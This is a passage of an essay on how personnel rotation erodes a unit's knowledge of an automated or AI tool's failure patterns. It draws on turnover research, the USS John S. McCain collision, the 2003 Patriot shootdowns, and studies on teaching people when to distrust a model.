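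The most relevant evidence comes from ambulance crews. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, studied ambulance runs to injured patients in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005. Earlier studies used company-wide totals, which count the experience of people who left years ago as if they still worked there. The ambulance data identified the paramedics on each run, so the researchers could separate skill decay from turnover. Both contributed to organizational forgetting, and the effect of turnover was twice as large.

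Their model makes it easier to see what would change in a headquarters. A paramedic's useful experience at time t is

e(t) = λe(t − 1) + φ(t)

where φ(t) is what she has just added and λ is the share of her older experience that is still useful. When λ is below 1, she is losing some of her skill. When she leaves, the company keeps only a share γ of her experience, perhaps because she trained her colleagues or changed how they work. If her replacement's new experience is worth as much as hers would have been, the company loses 1 − λ of her old experience to ordinary skill decay, which would have happened anyway, and λ − γ because she left.

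With invented values of 0.9 for λ and 0.7 for γ, the loss is 0.1 from decay and 0.2 from turnover, which matches the ratio that David and Brachet found. If only the sergeant knows a failure pattern and she has never mentioned it to anyone, the section keeps none of that knowledge when she leaves, so γ is zero. If λ is still 0.9, the loss from turnover is 0.9, nine times the loss from decay. She is also unlikely to forget a pattern that she checks for every day. For knowledge of this kind, almost all of the loss probably comes from people leaving, and refresher training for the people who stay would do little to prevent it.

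David and Brachet argue that a lack of records makes both kinds of forgetting worse, since veterans can't refresh their memories and newcomers have nothing to read. They also argue that turnover hurts less when technology is changing, because the experience that leaves would soon have become less useful anyway. If a vendor replaces a model twice a year and each new version makes different errors, much of what the sergeant takes with her in June might have been out of date by December. Rotation would then look less harmful, but only because the knowledge of the people who stayed would be going out of date too. Error patterns that come from the unit's material rather than the model, such as confusing two enemy units with similar names, may last through more updates.

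Ambulance work differs from staff work in ways that probably affect the size of the loss. A dispatcher has to send whichever crew is near and free, so an ambulance company can do little to match its best people to the hardest cases. An intelligence section can give the partner army's reports to whoever knows them best, which protects the section while that person is there but leaves it more exposed after she leaves.

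No one seems to have done a comparable study of people who use an AI tool. A researcher could copy the design of the ambulance study if an office recorded who accepted, checked or corrected each of the tool's outputs. The researcher would compare how many of the tool's errors the office caught before and after someone left the post, during a period when the model didn't change. Without such a record, an office that starts to miss more errors can't tell whether the cause is lost knowledge, a busy month or a bad update.

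### Teams with a new member

Rotation also damages transactive memory. Argote, Aven and Kush (2018), in *The Effects of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory*, tested this with 109 groups of four people at an American university. Each group had to build a small program to sort and filter news items. Each member had special instructions for a different building block of the program, but the researchers did not tell members that their information differed.

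The groups practised for half an hour. In some groups, the researchers then replaced one member, chosen at random, with a newcomer who had received the same training and special instructions as the person who left. The groups had another half-hour to build the program. In some groups all four members could message each other, while in others three could write only to the fourth, who served as a hub.

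In the groups where everyone could talk to everyone, transactive memory was weaker after a replacement. The average score on a 15-question survey was 52.4, compared with 55.1 in groups that had stayed together. In the hub groups it was slightly stronger after a replacement, at 52.9 compared with 50.9. Errors in the program followed the same pattern. Groups made two errors on average. Fully connected groups made about 0.7 more errors if they had a replacement, and hub groups made about 1.6 fewer. The increase in the fully connected groups could easily be chance, but the difference between the two kinds of group was statistically significant.

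Argote and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily a newcomer could fit in. In a hub group, she could see at once that everything went through one person, and the other members wrote to her more. In a fully connected group, the members had worked out during practice how to divide the work, and she could not see that arrangement.

The newcomer was given everything her predecessor knew at the start and lacked only half an hour's practice. Even with this nearly perfect handover of facts, transactive memory, the shared knowledge of who knows what, suffered in the fully connected groups. An analyst who knows an answer from her last posting, but whom nobody thinks to ask, is in much the same position.

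The experiment doesn't show that a captain should route every question about the tool through himself. Fully connected groups that had stayed together had the strongest transactive memory, and after a replacement, fully connected groups and groups with a hub scored about the same. A hub mainly made groups less sensitive to turnover, partly because they had less transactive memory to lose. The benefit that newcomers brought may also be specific to the task, which called for creative problem-solving. Checking summaries against a list of known errors leaves less room for new ideas. The groups had also practiced for only half an hour, and people who had worked in the same office for a year would have far more to unlearn.

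A 2007 experiment by Lewis and colleagues showed that an outdated picture of a group can hurt its performance. As Argote and colleagues describe it, groups in which one member had been replaced did worse than both groups that had stayed the same and groups in which everyone had been replaced. In groups with a strong transactive memory, the old members tended to ignore the newcomer's contributions and expected him to fill the departed member's role.

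The same thing could easily happen after the sergeant moves on. The captain keeps bringing questions about the partner army's reports to her old desk. He gets a sensible-sounding answer from her replacement, who has never compared one of those summaries with its original.

A completely new staff would have no such habits, which is one advantage of replacing everyone at once. But Lewis and colleagues studied small laboratory groups that had little knowledge to lose. A headquarters that replaced everyone would also lose every failure pattern that nobody had written down. Staggered tours are probably still better, but they mean that the staff's picture of who knows what keeps going out of date. With ten people on 36-month tours, somebody new arrives every three or four months, and the others have to update that picture each time.

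## Has missing knowledge of a machine's faults contributed to military accidents?

Missing knowledge of a machine's faults has contributed to at least two well-documented military accidents. In 2017 the crew of the American destroyer USS John S. McCain lost control of the ship although its steering was working, and ten sailors died. In 2003 crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence missile system shot down two friendly aircraft. Both times, people misunderstood what their automated system would do. Rotation played a smaller part than poor design, inadequate training and commanders' decisions.

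Neither accident involved a language model. Both systems followed fixed rules, and their operators had seconds or minutes to act, whereas a staff officer can usually reread a summary. But investigators worked out in detail what the McCain's crew believed about their machine, and comparable accounts of staffs that use chatbots are hard to find.

### The McCain's steering system

The McCain's crew steered with the Integrated Bridge and Navigation System (IBNS), a set of touch screens that lets a destroyer sail with fewer people on the bridge. The Navy installed it on the ship in 2016. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the accident for ProPublica, write that it gave trouble almost from the start. It kept raising steering alerts, most of them false alarms that the crew quickly cleared. In January 2017, technicians came aboard to look into a series of crashes. They couldn't reproduce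 the error, but told the captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, that the potential for such failures was "inherent". By March, his engineers were calling the system unstable. In the first three weeks of August, it raised 63 alerts, or three a day.

The crew could do little about this. The Navy was short of staff and had waived the requirement for a technician specially trained on the IBNS, so the usual remedy was to restart it. A Navy official told ProPublica that the service's system for tracking faults in major ship equipment held no reports mentioning the IBNS until after the collision, so anyone ashore who relied on those records would have thought the IBNS worked well.

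Sanchez came to distrust the system and often had the crew run it in backup manual mode, which turned off some of the automated functions. He had discussed it with two other captains in Japan, and all three thought the automated functions were too complex for crowded waters. Miller and colleagues connect his use of backup mode with the false alarms. On the night of the accident, he ordered backup mode within about a minute of a false alarm.

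He gave a different reason when the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, interviewed him. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision* (2019) reports that he did not mention the alarms as a factor. He said that backup mode gave a more direct link between the console and the steering, and that the crew were more comfortable with it. He said they had felt that way since the first sea trial, so the habit may be older than most of the alarms. Crews on other ships with the same system also commonly used backup mode, although the written guidance made a computer-assisted mode the normal one.

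Backup mode carried a risk that its users didn't see. In normal mode, steering passed from one station to another only if a sailor at each station took action, but in backup mode a sailor at one station could take it alone. The designers had good reason to allow this, since sailors elsewhere would need to take over at once if an attack destroyed the bridge. On an undamaged bridge, though, one wrong touch could transfer the steering without anyone else agreeing to it.

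Miller and colleagues write that the danger was not clear to Sanchez or even to the Navy. The US Navy's *Comprehensive Review* (2017), which examined four accidents from that year, says that the system's behaviour when it changed modes created "known vulnerabilities" that nobody had clearly explained to operators. If people in the Navy knew of them before the collision, that knowledge never reached the captains who were recommending backup mode to each other.

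### The last minutes before the collision

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the McCain was entering the Singapore Strait, one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. Sanchez saw that the helmsman was struggling to both steer and control the speed, so he ordered a sailor at the neighbouring station, the lee helm, to take over the speed. During the change, the steering also went to the lee helm, and nobody noticed.

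Nobody has established exactly who moved control of the steering to the lee helm. The NTSB concluded, in findings reprinted by PassageMaker, that somebody at the lee helm probably took control by accident and that backup mode made this possible. The helmsman turned his wheel, saw no effect and called out a loss of steering.

The ship started to drift left. It turned faster when the officers ordered a lower speed, because the controls for its two propeller shafts were no longer linked. According to the US Navy's report on the collision, the sailor at the lee helm slowed only the left shaft, and the right one kept driving the ship at 20 knots for another 68 seconds.

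Sanchez could see that the rudders were at zero but couldn't understand why the ship was turning. Miller and colleagues write that he and his second in command concentrated on the steering controls, which had often failed before. Soule notes in *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, a summary of the NTSB report, that the propeller displays were visible from almost anywhere on the bridge of a similar destroyer. Yet for more than a minute, nobody noticed that the shafts didn't match. The crew had correctly learned that this system often reported trouble with the steering, but that night this knowledge led them to focus on the wrong controls.

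An emergency button at the helm would have returned control of the steering to the helmsman, and the NTSB concluded that pressing it immediately would probably have prevented the collision. He didn't press it because he thought it would transfer control to a backup station in the stern. Many of his shipmates believed the same thing, and Miller and colleagues could not find out how the belief had started.

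The officer in charge of the watch had a different reason for not pressing the button. She thought, Soule writes, that the system was already in backup manual mode. It had been a few minutes earlier, but the NTSB report, as quoted in Professional Mariner, says that the system changed to a computer-assisted mode when the lee helm took control of the steering.

Sailors in the stern eventually took over the steering, but someone on the bridge, trying to help them, pressed the button there and took control away from them. The stern regained control, and about half a minute later the tanker Alnic MC struck the ship, three minutes and 19 seconds after the helmsman's first call.

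A widely shared false belief survives rotation as well as a true one. A newcomer to the McCain who asked several shipmates what the button did could easily have got the same wrong answer from all of them, and would have had good reason to trust it.

### What rotation contributed on the McCain

Transfers had put several people on the bridge who barely knew the equipment. Three of them, including the sailor at the lee helm and the boatswain's mate who supervised both stations, were on loan from the cruiser USS Antietam. That ship was under repair after running aground in January, and it did not have the IBNS. The boatswain's mate received no formal training on the new system, and Sanchez signed his qualification on the day he arrived. The boatswain's mate told investigators that other chief petty officers "just kind of went through it a little bit" with him.

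The loans were part of a wider practice. According to the US Navy's review, the service had lent 49 sailors since May from ships under maintenance to other ships based in Japan. Without them, many of the receiving ships could not have met the requirements to deploy.

Soule gives arrival dates for four of the people on the bridge, and all four had joined the ship within the previous three months. They were the boatswain's mate, the helmsman, the sailor at the lee helm, and the officer who gave the steering orders. If the Navy filled bridge duties at random from a crew on 36-month tours, only about one person in twelve would be that new. But it gives many of these duties to its most junior people, so newcomers are at the controls far more often than their share of the crew would suggest. An office might do the same by leaving the AI tool to its youngest analyst.

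The loans did harm mainly because sailors qualified on one system were treated as qualified on another. The chief petty officer in charge of training cleared the Antietam sailors without proper instruction because they had already qualified on their old ship and the McCain was busy. A staff could make the same mistake by assuming that an analyst who used a different language model in her last job also knows the current one's errors. Even a sailor from another destroyer with the IBNS might have needed time to adjust, because the manufacturer kept changing the system and the controls differed from ship to ship.

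Still, a more experienced bridge crew might not have done much better. The chief in charge of training had received 30 to 60 minutes of instruction on the system. According to Soule, the ship's qualification standard did not require sailors to show that they could transfer steering or engine control between stations. The written procedures on the bridge did not explain how to do it, and the manual on board was three years out of date. The helmsman, who was on his first ship, remembered making such a transfer once or twice.

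The investigators blamed these gaps, rather than the departure of sailors who had understood the system. Rotation did more damage by bringing in people with the wrong knowledge than by removing those who knew the system. If nobody had left the McCain after 2016, the crew would have had another year's practice, but much of it would have been in backup mode and little would have covered the transfer that went wrong.

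Several other things made the accident more likely. The screen showed which station controlled the steering in a small box of green text, only slightly larger than the type in an ordinary document, and the NTSB found that this design made the crew's errors more likely. The 14 people on watch had averaged about five hours' rest in the previous day, and the NTSB singled out the sailor at the lee helm as especially tired. Sanchez had rejected advice to bring in extra, more specialised crew before entering the strait, because he wanted them to sleep another hour. He then rearranged the controls in heavy traffic, which the NTSB considered an avoidable risk.

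The Navy and the NTSB agree that the crew didn't understand the system well enough, but they assign the main responsibility differently. The US Navy's report gives three causes: the crew lost track of the situation after mistakes with the controls, broke the international rules for avoiding collisions, and knew too little about the steering and propulsion. It blames many of the captain's decisions but says no single person bears full responsibility. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as the Navy's failure to oversee the ship effectively, which led to too little training and inadequate procedures.

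Sanchez and the chief both pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. The charge against the chief included failing to "gain a proper understanding" of the system. A Navy spokesman later told ProPublica that the system had not played a major role, and cited failings including complacency and overconfidence. That explanation is hard to accept in full because all four ships in the Navy's review, including the McCain, had passed their navigation certifications, so the Navy's tests had not detected how little this crew knew.

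### Patriot and the warning of 1992

The Army had better and much earlier information about Patriot than the McCain's crew had about their steering. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an insider's account by an Army research psychologist who had worked on air defence for more than 35 years.

Patriot can engage targets in semi-automatic mode, where it fires only if a person authorises the shot, or in automatic mode, where it fires unless a person stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where commanders would have accepted a very high risk of error. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where it is easier to mistake one object for another. Early studies, including some of Hawley's, suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable for use against aircraft. When the Army first fielded Patriot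 in 1984, its guidance was not to use that mode.

The Army began with a fairly accurate idea of where Patriot was likely to fail. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to direct each engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports that Patriot misidentified what it was tracking and nearly caused the loss of a friendly aircraft, though none of these incidents ended in a shootdown. (The clock error that stopped a Patriot battery from engaging a Scud at Dhahran was a separate fault.) In Hawley's view, the Army came out of the war very pleased with Patriot and soon trusted the automatic mode far more than it should have.

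A crew can learn a great deal from a close call, but it is also easy to interpret one as a success. If the system nearly made a mistake but nobody died and the war went well, an officer who heard about it afterwards could conclude that the safeguards had worked. Nobody could prove him wrong without a record of how often close calls happened.

In 1992 Hawley reviewed the research on how people work with automated systems and wrote a paper applying it to air defence. He had already urged the developers of the system and its training to be cautious with automatic mode, without success. The paper was not published until 2005. In the meantime, he writes, the Army reduced its crews' experience and training. Later tests of the system produced similar incidents, and the Army did not act on those either.

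### The two aircraft of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot air-defence system classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and destroyed the jet.

Commanders then wanted a second look before units fired on anything else. They left Patriot in automatic mode but had the units put their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone set a launcher to "ready". This seemed to put a person back in charge of the decision to fire.

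Soon afterwards, radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for a shot. But the units under him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the Patriot missile's own seeker, which it uses for the last part of its flight, found a US Navy F-18 instead. Hawley thinks the director either didn't know the units were in automatic mode or forgot, under pressure, what his order would do.

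An Army board of inquiry recommended formally reprimanding the director because it judged that he had enough information after the launch to abort the missile in flight. It also criticised the Army's training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. Hawley accepts the criticism of training but considers the reprimand unfair. He argues that the board judged the director with hindsight, and that both crews did what their training and commanders had taught them. This account of the board's reasoning comes from Hawley, who is hardly a neutral witness, since he had predicted this sort of accident and the Army had ignored him.

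### What rotation contributed to the Patriot shootdowns

With 36-month tours, a unit would have replaced its people four times in the twelve years between the two wars, so hardly anyone at a console in 2003 would have sat at one in the same unit in 1991. Units may have lost the lesson of the close calls when the people who had experienced them left.

Hawley doesn't say that personnel rotation contributed to the shootdowns, and the timing counts against it. The Army rejected his advice in 1992, when many veterans of the Gulf War must still have been serving. It had the knowledge and chose to act differently. A departed expert also couldn't have warned about the hidden danger in the standby arrangement, because commanders invented that arrangement only after the first shootdown.

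Rotation did more to prevent expertise from forming in the first place. Hawley wrote in 2017 that Patriot crews still did not stay in hands-on roles long enough to become truly proficient, and that routine Army personnel practices got in the way. A crew that thoroughly understood Patriot's logic might have realised that "ready" meant "fire", even though the standby arrangement was new. Hawley gives no figures for how long crews stay or would need to stay, so we can't tell how much difference longer tours would have made.

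Other causes were at least as important. Patriot's automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement once it had begun. Hawley blames training that aimed to certify crews quickly, and a command climate in which everyone was expected to trust the system. He also discusses boredom. After the shootdowns, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence school at Fort Bliss asked how crews could stay alert through almost 24 hours of nothing followed by a minute of panic. Hawley answers that people are very bad at this, however good they are at the rest of the job. Even a crew that had served together for ten years would sometimes fail to react in time.

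The accidents also pushed the services from relying on Patriot too much to relying on it too little within weeks. After the F-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence, although a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask. Patriot units did not fire again in that war, and fortunately no more ballistic missiles came. Neither the earlier policy nor the new one depended on knowing which tracks Patriot was likely to get wrong.

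The Army later accepted that the system could be wrong and began teaching crews to question Patriot's identification of a target. Yet Hawley reports that similar incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. One of the Army's investigators told him that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that went wrong, but Hawley thinks that researchers like him can predict the kinds of error people will make with an automated system and very little about when or how often. A busy commander can easily put off acting on such a warning, because the system will probably work the next day.

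### Workarounds that carry hidden risks

People used backup mode on the McCain and standby launchers in Iraq because they had stopped trusting an automated system and these settings seemed to give them more control. In each case, the setting also changed how the system behaved in a way they had not understood. The US Navy's review describes a "false reliance on configurations that were perceived to work more efficiently", though it applies this to all four accidents it examined.

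Official workarounds can have the same problem. In 2014 the Navy discovered that one component of the IBNS malfunctioned if it tracked more than 150 ships at once, according to Miller and colleagues. Sailors had instructions to delete ships from the system before it reached that limit, and to cut off the feed from the international ship-tracking network if too much information arrived. This kept the system running but left the crew with an incomplete picture of nearby traffic. They were most likely to reach the limit in crowded water, where they most needed a complete picture.

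Experience is a poor guide to risks like these, because the benefit of a workaround appears every day and the cost may appear once in many years. Suppose that each use of a risky setting carries a one in 1,000 chance of a serious accident, and that a captain uses it 200 times during his tour. The chance that he never has an accident is

0.999^200 ≈ 82%

If three such captains pool their experience of 600 uses, there is still a 55% chance that none of them has had an accident. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real risk. The captains' agreement would be only weak evidence that the setting was safe, though it would be good evidence that it was convenient. Rotation makes the problem worse because each new captain starts counting from zero and may never hear about his predecessor's close calls.

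People can also draw the wrong lesson from an accident. Sanchez's order to divide steering and speed between two sailors set off the events that led to the collision, so a crew that knew only that much might decide never to divide them. The Navy's new instructions instead required every destroyer captain to divide the two jobs whenever the ship used the IBNS. The Maritime Executive reports that the NTSB recommended that ships stay in the computer-assisted modes except in an emergency, and that sailors show they can transfer control before they qualify. Dividing the work was sensible, but it was dangerous to do it in heavy traffic, with people who had hardly practised it, in a mode that let one station take over the steering unilaterally.

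The hypothetical intelligence section could easily create a workaround of this kind. Its staff want the language model to stop dropping dates, so they make it fill in a fixed template with lines for the date, place and unit. The model stops dropping dates, but the template has no line for uncertainty, and the model now more often states as fact something the original described as possible. Because the summaries look better, only someone who regularly reads the originals would notice that this error has become more common.

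When that person leaves, her replacement inherits the template, sees that the dates are always there, and has no reason to suspect it. The McCain collision led investigators to examine backup mode within months. A doubtful sighting presented confidently in a briefing seldom causes anything so visible, so the section might keep using its template through several rotations.

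## Can failure patterns be taught in words, or must they be experienced?

Written descriptions can teach some failure patterns, mainly those with a cue a newcomer can recognise. But in experiments, people who had only heard that a tool could fail caught fewer of its errors than people who had seen it fail. The evidence therefore favours giving newcomers both a short description and practice on real cases, although such training did not improve people's work in one test with a language model.

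### Descriptions shown beside the case

A behaviour description is a short written statement of how a model performs on a specific group of cases, such as "the model often drops the date when it summarises an old report". Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested these descriptions with 225 crowd workers on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. On each task, some people worked alone, some had AI advice, and some had the same advice plus descriptions.

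Each participant judged 30 items. The researchers made up the AI's advice so that it was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only two of five in one difficult group and one of five in another. They told participants that the AI was 90% accurate. Participants in the description condition also saw, with each difficult item, a line about how badly the AI did on items of that kind.

| Task | Difficult groups | Overall accuracy with advice and descriptions | Source of the gain |
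|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | Reviews under 50 words; reviews with more than three exclamation marks | Higher than working alone | Trusting the AI on ordinary reviews |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference | None overall |
| Birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | Higher than working alone | Trusting the AI on ordinary birds, and correcting it on woodpeckers |

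People with descriptions did not do significantly better overall on any of the tasks than people who had only the AI's advice. The clearest evidence that the descriptions themselves helped comes from the woodpeckers. People with only the AI's advice were significantly worse at telling the two species apart than people working alone, and adding descriptions removed that disadvantage.

On the difficult reviews, descriptions made no significant difference. Cabrera and colleagues think people knew that the AI was probably wrong but didn't know whether to override it. Yet each review was either genuine or fake, so reversing advice that was right 20% of the time would have given the right answer 80% of the time. Few people can have done this consistently. A line on a checklist should therefore give both the error and the remedy, such as "copy the date from the original".

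People given descriptions of the AI's failures relied more on it for ordinary reviews, perhaps because they inferred from a list of exceptions that everything else was safe. In the invented intelligence section, that inference would be nearly right, but two of the ten bad summaries each day fit none of the twelve patterns, and a newcomer who thinks the list is complete will miss them.

The satellite images left little room for improvement. People working alone were right about 90% of the time, while the AI was right on only 73% of the items they saw.

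People also seemed to need practice to use the descriptions well. On the reviews, those who had descriptions started out about as accurate as those with advice alone, then improved by about 0.6 percentage points with each review. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the evidence is only suggestive.

The experiment didn't test memory, because each description appeared exactly when it applied. An analyst who read a checklist in her first week has to notice for herself, months later, that a report fits one of its lines. Software could do some of this, for example by flagging every report more than a month old.

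### Rules taught in advance

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a form of onboarding, or training before people use a tool, based on written rules. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, participants had to describe an AI's strong and weak areas themselves, and only half did so accurately. In the 2023 study, an algorithm found groups of cases in which people tended to rely on the AI wrongly, and a language model described each group in a sentence.

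In one task, people used an AI to help them decide whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. Some took lessons first. In each lesson, they judged a photograph with the AI's help and learned whether they and the AI had been right. They then read the rule for photographs of that kind, saw how well people and the AI did on them, and looked at more examples. At the end, they repeated any lesson they had got wrong. In the test that followed, people who had taken the lessons were right 82.6% of the time, compared with 77.2% for people who used the AI without lessons.

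A third group got examples and feedback but no written rules. They scored 80.4%, which was not significantly better than having no lessons. The two kinds of training were only 2.2 points apart, with standard errors of 1.3 and 1.4 points, so the gap could easily be chance. The researchers also used a different algorithm to choose the examples for the training without rules, so even a real gap might not be due to the rules.

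The lessons did not help people who answered exam questions with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. They scored 74.4% with the lessons and 75.0% without. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the model's explanations often already expressed uncertainty. Participants also got only 52.8% right on their own, so those who knew that the model was weak on a question usually had no better answer. An analyst who doubts a summary can open the original, so she faces the same difficulty only when the original is in a language she can't read or when there is nothing to check against.

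Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for other explanations of this failure and think the rules may have been poor. They tested the same algorithm on sets of questions where they already knew a model's failure patterns. Its descriptions scored, at best, an average of 3.25 out of 5 for how well they matched those patterns, and descriptions that scored 3 often left out something important.

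They also argue that accuracy on the task is the wrong measure, since someone can learn when to distrust a model without being able to answer the question. They asked 20 people, mainly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, whether they would use the model for each of 20 exam questions, then taught them the descriptions from the 2023 study and asked again. Eighteen of the 20 got better at predicting when the model would fail, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations). However, they used the same questions both times and had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions twice.

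Teaching also made some predictions worse. The share of correct predictions fell from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios, and from 50% to 8% on questions about machine learning. People seem to have applied descriptions to questions that didn't fit them well. Staff could easily do the same with "the model confuses units with similar names", because it is unclear how similar the names have to be. Adding one pair of names that the model confuses and one pair that it handles well would make the description more precise.

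Stringham and colleagues propose two measures for deciding which patterns are worth teaching. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fit the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong outputs that fit the pattern divided by the number of right ones that do. In the invented section, the twelve patterns together cover 8 of the 10 errors, or 80%, and have an error ratio of 8/22, or 0.36.

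Their own cutoff was an error ratio of 0.5, which the section's patterns would on average fail to reach. But they say the cutoff should depend on the stakes, and the payoffs from the assembly-line game give a way to choose one. The limit found there for the chance of an error was g/(g + c), with g the gain from accepting a right output and c the loss from accepting a wrong one. In terms of the error ratio, a pattern deserves a warning when

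error ratio > g/c

A cutoff of 0.5 therefore suits work in which a wrong output does twice as much harm as a right one does good. If the harm from a wrong date in a briefing is ten times the benefit of the time saved by skipping the original, the cutoff is 0.1, and the section's typical pattern easily exceeds it.

### Meeting a failure in training

The best evidence for teaching failure patterns through experience comes from a study by psychologists in Berlin, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008). Engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the cause. The psychologists warned all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. Half the students also met two failures during training, in which something broke and the aid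 raised no alarm.

The first time such a failure occurred in the test, 80% of the trainees who had only been warned about it didn't notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced such failures before. The next time, the figures were 22% and 18%. The warned trainees had learned from a single real failure what they hadn't learned from the warning. People can learn the same way at work, but they would miss a real error in the process.

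At the end of the test, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the trainees followed it. Those who had met missing alarms in training did no better than the others. In an earlier experiment by the same group, trainees who had met wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more carefully but did not watch more closely for missing alarms. The 2008 analysis included only 23 students, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But if the result carries over to staff work, an analyst who has practised spotting dropped dates won't be any better at spotting a convoy that the model has counted twice.

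Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, repeated the comparison with 88 students, again warning all of them. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave all of them a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of these 44 followed it (4.5%), compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail (20%). In the two-hour sessions, students who had seen an early failure kept checking more thoroughly throughout, even as their trust in the aid slowly recovered. But two hours is very short compared with a 36-month tour.

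In all, eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis. Five of them had opened all the data they needed to see that it was wrong, but four of those five couldn't correctly recall what they had looked at. An instruction to "open the original" can fail in the same way if staff open the file without reading it carefully. A practice case at least tests whether someone has noticed the error, unlike a tick on a checklist.

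*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, concludes more pessimistically that both experts and novices wrongly follow automated aids, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. This is compatible with the Berlin results if "prevent" means "eliminate", because some students who had met a failure still missed the next one. Training that cuts such errors from 20% to 4.5% is still well worth having.

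These experiments compared experience with a general warning. The researchers didn't give anyone a specific description, such as "the aid often misses slow leaks of nitrogen", and a good one might have taught them much of what a real failure would. For a staff deciding whether to write down its failure patterns, a comparison between specific descriptions and experience is probably the most important one still missing.

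### Rare errors on a list

Decision researchers have found that people treat rare events differently depending on how they learn about them, a pattern called the description-experience gap. In a typical experiment, some people read the odds of a gamble, while others learn them by trying the gamble repeatedly. People tend to give a rare outcome too much weight when they read about it and too little when they learn about it from experience.

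Small samples explain part of the gap. Suppose that a model errs on 5% of some kind of report and an analyst checks 20 of them. She finds one error on average, but the chance that she finds none is

0.95^20 ≈ 36%

She has only a 26% chance of finding two or more errors, so she is more likely to see too few than too many. People also tend to give recent cases more weight, so an error from last spring gradually stops affecting what they do.

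The experiments mostly involved gambles for small sums, so applying their results to lists of AI errors is a guess. If they do apply, a newcomer who reads such a list will at first check too much, because every error on it will seem likely. As she gets used to the job, she will find nothing on most checks and may end up checking too little.

In the invented section, the average pattern fits 2.5 reports a day, so each of the ten analysts receives one about every four days. The model gets 27% of them wrong. If the newcomer opens the original every time, her first five checks take about a month, and there is a 21% chance that none of them finds an error. If the error occurs on only one such report in twenty, the chance is 77%. After five checks without an error, she could reasonably decide that the list is out of date.

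Writing the error rate next to each pattern should help, because the newcomer would know to expect a run of clean checks. But in large randomised experiments, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, found that people's trust depended on both the accuracy they were told and the accuracy they saw, and that the effect of the stated figure could change with what they saw. The newcomer's trust will therefore depend on what she sees in her first few weeks as well as on the rate written on the checklist.

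The wording of the error rate matters too. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) reports a study of people who used a machine's predictions to detect deception. Telling them the machine's accuracy raised their trust in it, even when the figure was only 50%. The effect almost disappeared when the researchers also explained the figure as a frequency. So "About one in four of these summaries is wrong" is probably a better warning than "73% accurate".

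### Which of the section's patterns fit in a sentence

Dropped dates are easy to describe in a sentence: "If a report is more than a week old, copy the date from the original." Users can see how old a report is before they read the summary, and copying the date takes seconds. A sentence can also cover confusion between units with similar names, provided that it gives the general rule and mentions the current pair only as an example, so that it still makes sense after both units have moved away.

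The error of counting one convoy twice is just as easy to describe, but a procedure would help a newcomer more than a warning. For example, she could sort the sightings by time and place before adding up the vehicles. The only written warning a unit can give her about a "possibly" restated as fact is to open the original source for any claim that would change a decision.

Some of what the sergeant knows about the partner army's reports is harder still to write down. Suppose the partner army describes what it has seen and what it expects in the same paragraph, and the model sometimes reports an expected move as one that has already happened. The sergeant has never worked out this pattern. She notices that a summary has a supply company arriving before its fuel, and says that it "reads wrong". If the captain asks her to write something for her replacement, she may write "be careful with the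 partner army's reports", which is too vague to help.

Part of her feel for these summaries comes from knowing how that army operates, which a list of the model's errors can't teach. But if she saves ten bad summaries with their originals, her replacement can compare them, and a colleague may find the rule she never put into words.

Some wrong outputs do contain visible signs of error. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer questions with help from a language model. When the model explained its answers, people relied on them more, whether they were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or when the model gave sources. Newcomers can learn to look for such contradictions, but a summary that turns "possibly" into a fact may contain none.

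### A short description plus practice on saved failures

The evidence favours giving a newcomer one or two sentences on each failure pattern and having her practise on real failures the unit has saved. The traffic-light lessons are the closest test, and they worked, but the similar lessons about GPT-3.5 did not. In both cases, crowd workers took a test soon after the lessons. Nobody seems to have tried this combination on military staff or on summaries of reports, or to have checked whether people still remember the patterns months later.

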